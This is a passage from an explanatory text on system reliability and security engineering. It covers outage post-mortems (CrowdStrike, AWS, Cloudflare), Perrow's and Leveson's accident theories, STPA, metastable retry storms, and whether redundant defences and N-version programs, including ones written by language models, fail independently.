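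The approach helps least at the upload form. Rose and colleagues accept that a company can't control its customers' devices, and that the principles don't directly apply to pages anyone can open without logging in. A thief with a valid account can still do whatever that account allows. The policy engine and the program that carries out its decisions also become very attractive targets. An attacker who controls them can gain access to resources across the company, and if they fail, much of the company's work stops.

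NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero trust systems from commercial products. This shows that companies can build such systems, but doesn't measure how well the systems resist attack.

### Working with an intruder inside

Zero trust relies partly on noticing that a request looks wrong. *Cyber resiliency* aims to keep a system doing its job even when nobody has noticed the intruder. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) is meant to help organisations anticipate attacks, withstand them, recover from them and adapt. It gives examples of intruders who are very hard to detect, such as one who alters a compiler so that it adds malicious code to every program it builds. Programmers can't find this code by reading their source code, because the compiler adds it during the build.

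Many of the techniques NIST recommends therefore don't depend on detecting the attack. *Non-persistence* means keeping parts of a system only for a limited time, as the photograph service does with its nightly rebuilds. *Deception* includes planting false targets, such as a fake archive that wastes the attacker's time. *Diversity* means using different products for the same job, so that a single exploit is less likely to work on all of them.

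With two different decoders, for example, the photograph service could switch one off when the team suspects a problem with it and keep accepting uploads through the other. But if the service uses both every day and each has access to private pictures, theft may become easier, because an attacker needs to find a flaw in only one of them. The service therefore still needs the sandbox to protect the pictures.

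### How long intruders go unnoticed

In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving a backdoor named BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have usually deleted the record of how the intruder got in.

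At 50,000 pictures a day, an attacker who stayed on one image machine for 122 days would have access to 6.1 million pictures. The nightly rebuild would greatly reduce that number if the attacker could not easily get back in.

The real figures may be worse, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that someone discovered, and it knows most about those it was hired to investigate. A stay can also be short because the attackers revealed themselves, rather than because the defences were good. Ransomware gangs make a victim's data unusable and demand payment, so they have reason to announce themselves. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victims first learned of the break-in from the attackers. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean cases, so it doesn't show that defenders have become slower. Across all cases, organisations found the first evidence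 themselves 52 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent the year before.

Some attackers leave very little time to respond. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The second group may not use these tools immediately. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second group became active after about 70 minutes and eventually destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware.

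Reactor operators usually have substantial time to prevent core damage. A company that waits for somebody to read an alarm may have an hour or less to respond, which is a strong reason to prefer automatic limits.

Recovery systems also need protection. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups search for and delete backups, and attack the systems that control logins. It advises companies to keep copies that are offline or impossible to alter, and to restore their systems in a separate environment with its own logins. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the main network may be able to destroy the backups.

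### What extra layers miss, and what they add

None of the protection around the decoder prevents the two cheapest attacks in the earlier attack tree, stealing a login and bribing an employee. Saydjari (2020), in *Cybersecurity Key Principles*, argues that depth is useless without *breadth*, or coverage of the different kinds of attack. Ideally, every kind of attack would be equally difficult and would cost more than the attacker is willing to spend.

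A team can't deliberately defend against a kind of attack it hasn't thought of, but it can partly avoid this problem by assuming that an attacker controls each part of the system in turn, including employees' accounts. Even a list of parts may have gaps, though. Many organisations, for example, did not know which of their products contained Log4j.

Layers can also make people careless. A team that trusts its sandbox may put off repairing the decoder. The IAEA guards against this in nuclear plants with two rules. Operators must not keep running a plant without one element of its defences just because the others are in place, and a plan for managing accidents does not excuse design faults. Web companies seldom follow rules this strict.

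Each layer also adds software that may have faults. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in a logging library, and logging is a defence. Security tools are especially risky because they often need access to the whole machine. A scanner that checks uploads for malicious pictures has to interpret those pictures, so it may have the same kind of flaw as the decoder, with far more access. Saydjari warns that attackers target the security system first, because disabling it makes everything else easier to attack. A sandbox is usually a better choice than a scanner, because it reduces a risky program's access instead of giving another program more.

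Security tools can also cause harm without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

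## Failures that arise from interactions between working parts

The update that crashed those computers was a list of patterns for recognising attacks, not program code. CrowdStrike's *sensor*, a program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, compares these patterns with activity on the machine. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20 of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch did no harm for months, because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st field and so the sensor never read that field. On 19 July 2024 a new pattern required a particular value there. The sensor read past the end of its 20 values, and Windows crashed.

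CrowdStrike had checked the list with a validator, but the validator was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted anything in the last field. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on these checks and on four earlier patterns that had worked. It released the list at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. At the time, it released new sensor versions in stages, but not new lists. It has since made the sensor check the number of values before reading them, added tests for every field, and begun releasing lists in stages.

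The sensor had lacked the check since February, but this fault caused a disaster only in combination with a new list and an error in the validator. An engineer could still reasonably blame the missing check. Some researchers, however, think that looking for the faulty part is usually a mistake, because the worst accidents come from the way parts combine.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the strongest case for this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed, because a light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close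 it. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't intend and the operators can't easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to stop and think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a surprise in one department rarely stops the others.

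Testing can't cover every combination of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even before counting the different orders in which events can happen. Adding safety devices creates still more combinations. Perrow also thought that better management could not solve the problem, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires operators who immediately follow a central plan. He doubted that an organisation could have both.

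Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear power, where he thought one such accident could do too much harm.

### Leveson's view of safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that an accident can happen without any part failing, but she thinks engineers can design systems to prevent such accidents. Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a set of *controllers*, which may be people, programs or organisations. Each controller gives commands to some process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a *process model*, its picture of the state of the process. An accident happens when the controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a process model is wrong.

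NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that sensors in the legs had probably produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and that the software had treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could do this, and the software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring the signal.

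Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has engineers identify commands that would be unsafe and then work out why a controller might give them. Engineers have used it on aircraft, cars and medical devices, and some have begun to apply it to AI.

### STPA on the photograph service

Suppose the photograph service has a program, the publisher, that builds a settings file every five minutes and sends it to every machine. The file lists blocked accounts, the maximum picture size and the file types the decoder accepts. Frequent updates let the team respond to a new attack within minutes.

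The team first lists the losses that the analysis should prevent, such as strangers seeing private pictures or users being unable to reach their own. It then lists *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as machines running settings they can't process or settings that switch off a protection. The team turns each hazard into a design rule, such as "machines must never run settings they can't process".

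In the second step, the team draws the control structure. Engineers write the publisher's rules, the publisher sends files to the machines, and the machines send back feedback. While drawing this, the team may notice that the feedback shows only that a file has arrived, not whether the machine still works.

The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities.

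| How a command can be unsafe | The command "use these settings" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Machines never receive a setting that blocks a known attack |
| The controller gives it when it should not | Machines receive a file they can't read |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An old file arrives after a new one and replaces it |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The publisher keeps sending a file after machines have started to crash |

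In the fourth step, the team works out how each of these could happen. The publisher might send an unreadable file because its database returned every row twice, or because the program that checks the file and the program that reads it are written for different numbers of fields. The team can deal with both causes, and with others it has not thought of, by having each machine test a new file and keep the old one if the test fails. It can also have the publisher send the file to a few machines first and wait for those machines to report that they are healthy.

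This table is easy to fill in now because each of the outages of 2024 and 2025 matches one of its rows. A team working in 2023 might have settled for less interesting answers.

### An old plan replaces a new one

The third row describes what happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, on the night of 19 October 2025. Many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other programs find through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, writes plans that list the addresses to use. Another program, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect, and AWS runs three copies of it so that updates can continue if one fails.

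Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it finished, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it replaced the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan while it was in use, which removed the database's addresses from the directory. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

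Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued. While the database was unreachable, a program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its *leases*, the temporary agreements that let it control them. It tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that leases timed out before it could finish, and it put the failed ones back in the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, which cleared the backlog about three hours after the database had recovered. Delayed network updates then caused problems elsewhere, and the whole event lasted more than 14 hours.

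AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to test the recovery of its server manager and to limit new work based on the length of the queue.

### A retry storm that outlasts its trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named a pattern that fits the trouble with the leases. In a *metastable failure*, an event pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the event ends.

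The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* describes a database that can answer 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. Dividing these numbers by ten gives a plausible busy evening at the photograph service, when users upload 28 pictures a second and the resizers can finish 30. As before, the front end resubmits a picture if it isn't finished within five seconds. The resizers work through the queue in order, including pictures that the front end has already resubmitted.

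Now suppose a fault stops the resizers for ten seconds.

1. Users upload 28 × 10 = 280 pictures during the fault. The front end resubmits the 140 from the first five seconds, so 420 are waiting when the resizers restart.
2. A new picture has to wait 420 ÷ 30 = 14 seconds. That is longer than five seconds, so the front end now submits every picture twice.
3. The resizers receive 56 pictures a second and finish 30, so the queue grows by 26 a second. After a minute it holds 420 + 26 × 60 = 1,980 pictures, and the wait is 66 seconds.

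Without resubmissions, 280 pictures would have been waiting, and the resizers would have cleared them in 140 seconds with their spare capacity of two a second. Resubmissions instead keep the service overloaded until somebody intervenes or uploads fall below 15 a second, when the resizers can handle even the doubled load. The service would therefore recover without help at its daily average of about 12 uploads a second.

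The usual remedy is *load shedding*, turning away some requests so the system can handle the rest. If the front end accepts only 10 uploads a second, the resizers receive at most 20, and the queue shrinks by at least 10 a second. After about three minutes, the wait falls below five seconds and the resubmissions stop.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to fit the pattern. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures, and engineers used load shedding to end more than 55 per cent of them. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours. The researchers had to rely on what companies chose to publish and marked several cases as only plausible. Their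 figures suggest that metastable failures are a common cause of severe outages, but don't show how common they are among failures in general.

These failures are good evidence that danger can lie in the system as a whole. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the service can accept 3,000. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The operator has deliberately accepted this risk to save money, so there is no bug to fix.

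Engineers may be able to foresee metastable failures, although Bronson and colleagues call them "black swan events", which nothing in the past points to. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, recommends their paper but thinks it overstates how new the problem is, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already know such problems well. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing theory and simulation to predict the conditions in which a service is vulnerable. The resizer calculation is a very simple version of this analysis, and the team could have done it before the service opened.

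### Faulty error handling

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, found that most catastrophic failures had much more ordinary causes than the combinations too strange to test that we might expect if Perrow is right. They took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data on many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users.

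In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that it should have survived but handled it incorrectly. The same was true of only 25 per cent of the other failures. In one case, the error-handling code was little more than a "TODO" comment, and a rare restart left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another, one client with faulty memory reported damage in almost every block of data it read. The server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as permanently lost for all clients.

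The researchers judged that simple tests or careful code review would have found the faults behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. Most of the 198 failures needed more than one event, usually in a particular order, so nobody was likely to predict them. But a tester can trigger the error directly and see whether the program survives, without predicting the sequence that leads to it, just as a team can test a sandbox without knowing how an attacker will take over the decoder.

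The study by Yuan and colleagues covers only five data systems, and 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures came from one of them, HBase. It also can't show how often error handling works, because users don't report errors that the software handles correctly. The study is still good evidence that many failures that look like accidents of the whole system depend on a fault someone could have found in one part.

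Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 followed the same pattern. The company passes traffic to its customers' websites, and a program on its machines estimates whether each visitor is a person or an automated program, called a *bot*. Every few minutes the machines receive a new file listing the features the program uses to make this estimate. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had changed a database's permissions so that users could see some underlying tables as well as the usual ones. The query that built the file did not specify a database, so it began returning duplicate entries.

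The bot program normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The program, written in Rust, checked the size, so nothing overflowed, but nobody had written code to handle a failed check. The program stopped, and visitors to many websites saw error pages until the main traffic recovered about three hours later.

The cause was hard to recognise, as Perrow would have expected, and the team initially suspected an attack. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first it produced some good files and some bad ones, and the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence.

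### What reliability engineers do about it

After the outage, Cloudflare stopped sending such files to its whole network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a *gradual release*, in which a new configuration goes first to a small share of traffic, and the system automatically restores the previous version if problems appear. A machine that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one.

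Gradual release loosens the coupling that Perrow worried about. Suppose a bad settings file stops every machine that receives it, and the photograph service's engineers take ten minutes to notice. At a million uploads a day, about 7,000 uploads would fail if every machine had the file, but only about 70 if one machine in a hundred had it.

Some faults get through a gradual release. CrowdStrike used a staged release for the sensor that supplied only 20 values, and nothing went wrong because no pattern yet used the 21st field. A retry storm may also stay hidden until the new version carries the full evening load.

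Gradual release also delays protection against new attacks. Cloudflare had sent configurations across its network within seconds partly because attackers change their methods quickly. In December 2025 it rushed out a change to protect against a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. For about 25 minutes, the change stopped traffic to 28 per cent of the applications Cloudflare serves. A team can reasonably release some emergency fixes faster than others, but it will have tested those fixes less.

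Google's engineers popularised the *error budget*, which helps a team decide how much risk to take with ordinary changes. If the team promises that 99.9 per cent of uploads to the photograph service will succeed, 30,000 of the 30 million uploads in a month can fail. When the team has nearly used up this budget, it stops adding features and works on reliability. This works well for frequent, minor failures, but not for a leak of everyone's private pictures, because the team can't accept even one.

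Reliability engineers also write *post-mortems without blame*, in which they ask why a mistake seemed sensible to the person who made it and what would have limited the damage. Engineers who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know. None of the three companies' reports blames an individual. Published reports are still partly public relations, but these are detailed enough for other companies to check their own systems for the same faults.

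Safety work can cause an outage. In February 2026, Cloudflare engineers were replacing a risky manual process with an automatic one as part of their reliability programme. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up task that was supposed to request only the blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion. The task left one value in its request blank, so the server returned every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task began deleting them all. Tests had covered customer actions, but not a task running by itself. The task worked through the list gradually, and engineers stopped it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, or 25 per cent. Cloudflare plans to add a control that halts changes when they happen too fast or too widely.

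### Chaos engineering

Engineers can also look for dangerous interactions by deliberately causing small failures. Netflix developed this practice, called *chaos engineering*, after moving its video service to rented computers that could stop working at any time. Its Chaos Monkey program switched off randomly chosen machines during working hours, when engineers were available to respond.

A chaos experiment on the photograph service would start with a measure of normal operation, or *steady state*, such as the share of uploads finished within five seconds. The team might hypothesize that this share will stay the same if one of the 20 image machines fails. It would then switch off one machine and compare the affected uploads with a similar group that doesn't use that machine. To limit the damage, the team would expose only a small share of users to the failure and end the experiment if too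 many uploads failed.

Netflix reported encouraging results from real failures. In 2014 AWS had to restart many of its machines to fix a security flaw. Of Netflix's more than 2,700 database machines, 218 restarted and 22 of those did not come back, but Netflix said its customers had no downtime. In September 2015, a DynamoDB failure disrupted AWS in one region for more than four hours. Huang and colleagues list this outage as a metastable failure. Netflix had practised moving its traffic out of a whole region, and reported only a brief drop in availability.

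These are Netflix's own accounts of its successes, and it had also designed its service to survive lost machines, so they don't show how much the experiments contributed. An experiment can also test only the faults that engineers choose to inject, although one injected fault may have the same effect as many different causes. Experiments that could trigger a metastable failure need particular care, because switching the machine back on may not end a retry storm. The team has to keep the experiment small enough that losing everything inside it would be acceptable.

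### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow's main challengers were researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who in the 1980s began studying *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck. The researchers found that several people watched each landing and that even junior sailors could stop one. When work became intense, authority moved from the most senior people to those who knew most about the problem. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could combine central control with local judgement in this way.

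Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Leveson replied in 2004 that some of these organisations did not run the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show whether less successful organisations had the same habits.

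Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of a faulty connection at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm sounded there as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan had expected the record to support the optimists, but after finding so many close calls, he thought Perrow's theory fitted better. Optimists can still point out that none of the close calls led to a nuclear explosion.

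Perrow's claim that accidents are eventually inevitable is hard to refute because he did not say how often they should happen, so any number of safe years is consistent with it. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that teams running complex systems will keep missing some interactions. These teams still have a lot of control over how far the damage spreads. Cloudflare's error in February 2026 affected a quarter of one group of addresses, whereas the one in November disrupted most of its main traffic.

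### Whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss

Leveson's more hopeful position depends partly on whether engineers can find dangerous interactions before an accident. She and John Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in every comparison they knew of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test because the analysts can't rely on hindsight. But the summary comes from the people who developed and teach the method.

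Independent results are more mixed. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems, including a train door controller, with STPA and two older methods. The older methods were fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines the effects of each part failing. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two gave similar results overall, although STPA focused more on software and interactions.

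A longer list of hazards is useful only if it includes ones that would have caused harm. A better study would give separate teams the designs of real systems as they were before an outage, without telling them what happened, and count how many teams asked for a change that would have prevented the outage. The post-mortems from CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare would be good material, although it would be hard to find engineers who haven't read them.

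## Do layers of defence fail independently?

No method of analysis finds every hazard, so engineers also rely on layers of defence. A second layer helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

Suppose two layers each miss one attack in 100. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both layers miss 0.01 × 0.01 = one attack in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss one in 100, and the second layer adds nothing. Testing each layer separately gives the same results in both cases. A company that multiplies the failure rates, as people using the Swiss cheese model may be tempted to do, could underestimate how often both layers miss by a factor of 100.

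### Fukushima and common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several protections from a single cause. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, which had defences against a wave of about 6 metres. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators remained usable, and the fuel melted in three reactors.

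Most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi were in basements near the sea and needed seawater for cooling, so one wave could disable them all. One air-cooled generator above the water continued to run and kept two reactors safe. Two more air-cooled generators also escaped the flood, but the water ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors.

Engineers often allow for common causes with a number called β, the probability that when one component fails, a shared cause has also disabled the others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a calculation for a system with three identical components that works as long as two of them do. The system must fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. If each component fails with probability p, independently of the others, the system fails with probability about 3p², so p can be as high as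 0.018. With a realistic allowance for common causes, p has to be below about 0.005.

The data behind such values of β are sparse, and Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. More reliable generators would have failed less often in ordinary use, but flooding would still have disabled them.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Programs can also fail together, even when nothing physical connects them. In *N-version programming*, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. Some systems use two versions only to detect errors. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

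The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

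The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the 1,000,000 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, can be calculated similarly. The expected number of joint failures is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives as 127. The actual number was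 about ten times as high, or 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in borderline cases. Others forgot one of two cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first had also failed. Each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so one lecturer's teaching can't explain them.

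Voting among three programs still prevented most failures. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that it had tested casually written student programs rather than a disciplined development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In one, the researchers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and found only one pair of identical faults.

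Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already done their own testing. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. As far as they could tell, UCLA had never tested whether failures were independent. UCLA's specification for the six programs was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety.

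The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a NASA study in which four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. The study again found that the programs did not fail independently, but that voting among three of them still reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

The critics may still have been right that a better process would reduce shared failures, but they had no data to show it. All these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that engineers should not assume it when human lives are at risk.

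### Why separate teams fail together

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that we should expect such results even if the teams never communicate. Littlewood explains their model in terms of all the programs that teams might write from a specification. The share of these programs that would fail on input x is t(x), and an input with a high t(x) is hard.

Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability t(x), and the choice of one program doesn't affect the choice of the other, so both fail with probability t(x)². For a randomly chosen input, the probability that both fail is the mean of t(x)². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

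P(both fail) = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose t(x) is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest.

- The mean is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099, so multiplication gives a joint failure rate of about 1.2 in a million.
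- The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = about 100 in a million, which is 83 times as high.

If one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the probability that the other program also fails rises from about 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. Two teams writing decoders for the photograph service would probably both handle ordinary photographs correctly, but both might forget that a picture's width times its height can be too large for a 32-bit number.

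### How different methods can beat independence

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own hard inputs, so there are now two functions, t_A(x) and t_B(x):

P(both fail) = (mean of t_A) × (mean of t_B) + covariance of t_A and t_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. But it can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

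For example, suppose method B has the same failure rates as method A in the last calculation, but finds a different 1 per cent of inputs hard. Then a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail on about 0.2 inputs in a million (2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001²). That is about a sixth of the rate if the programs failed independently, and about 1/500 of the rate if both used method A.

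It is hard to know which differences in method will make different inputs hard to handle. A team can require two programming languages, but the arithmetic of picture sizes is the same in both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, mention an experiment in which different methods of finding software faults, used together, did better than they would have if their failures were independent. This suggests that a team may do better by adding code review to fuzzing than by adding a second, similar fuzzer.

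### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was never common, partly because writing a program several times is expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and researchers can now easily vary who writes the program and how.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

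The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points are nearly in a line. Using another language didn't prevent this. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

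Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful, because voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which program will be bad, but voting did much less to prevent failures caused by mistakes that many programs shared.

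In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by having 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After they removed programs that failed a basic check, single programs were fully correct 88 per cent of the time on average, and groups of five that voted were correct 91 per cent of the time. The table shows the groups' improvement as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

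| What the researchers varied | Share of the improvement when all five were the same | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. But no pairing of models was more reliable than the best model alone. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, which is a security concern because attackers often try such inputs.

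The study did not include the largest models available, and several it did include were old by 2026. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. A company that uses the same model to write and check its decoder should therefore not count the check as independent.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The Eckhardt–Lee formula averages over inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose an input with the highest t(x). In the earlier example, two randomly chosen programs both fail on a given hard input with probability 0.1², or one in 100. That is 100 times the average rate at which both fail, and more than 8,000 times the rate found by multiplying their average failure rates. If attackers can get copies of both programs, they can try inputs on their own machines until they find one that defeats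 both. The defender then needs to know whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still useful for deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know what attackers will try or which flaws they will find. They also show that the value of extra copies depends on the attack. The internet's address directory relies on 13 root servers. Physically destroying all of them takes nearly 13 times as much work as destroying one. If each has a different strong password, guessing them all also takes 13 times the effort. But if all the servers run the same flawed software, an exploit for one works on the rest with almost no extra effort.

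The same reasoning helps a team choose between security products. Suppose the photograph service can use either scanners that look for known malicious pictures or a monitor that looks for strange behaviour by the decoder. In this invented example, each scanner misses 1 per cent of known attacks and 90 per cent of new ones, while the monitor misses 20 per cent of both. If nine in ten attacks are known, a scanner misses 9.9 per cent overall, so it appears about twice as good as the monitor.

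It might then seem best to buy two scanners. If misses are independent within each type of attack, the results are:

| Pair | Attacks that both miss at present | Attacks that both miss if all are new |
|---|---|---|
| Two scanners | 8.1% | 81% |
| One scanner and the monitor | 2.0% | 18% |

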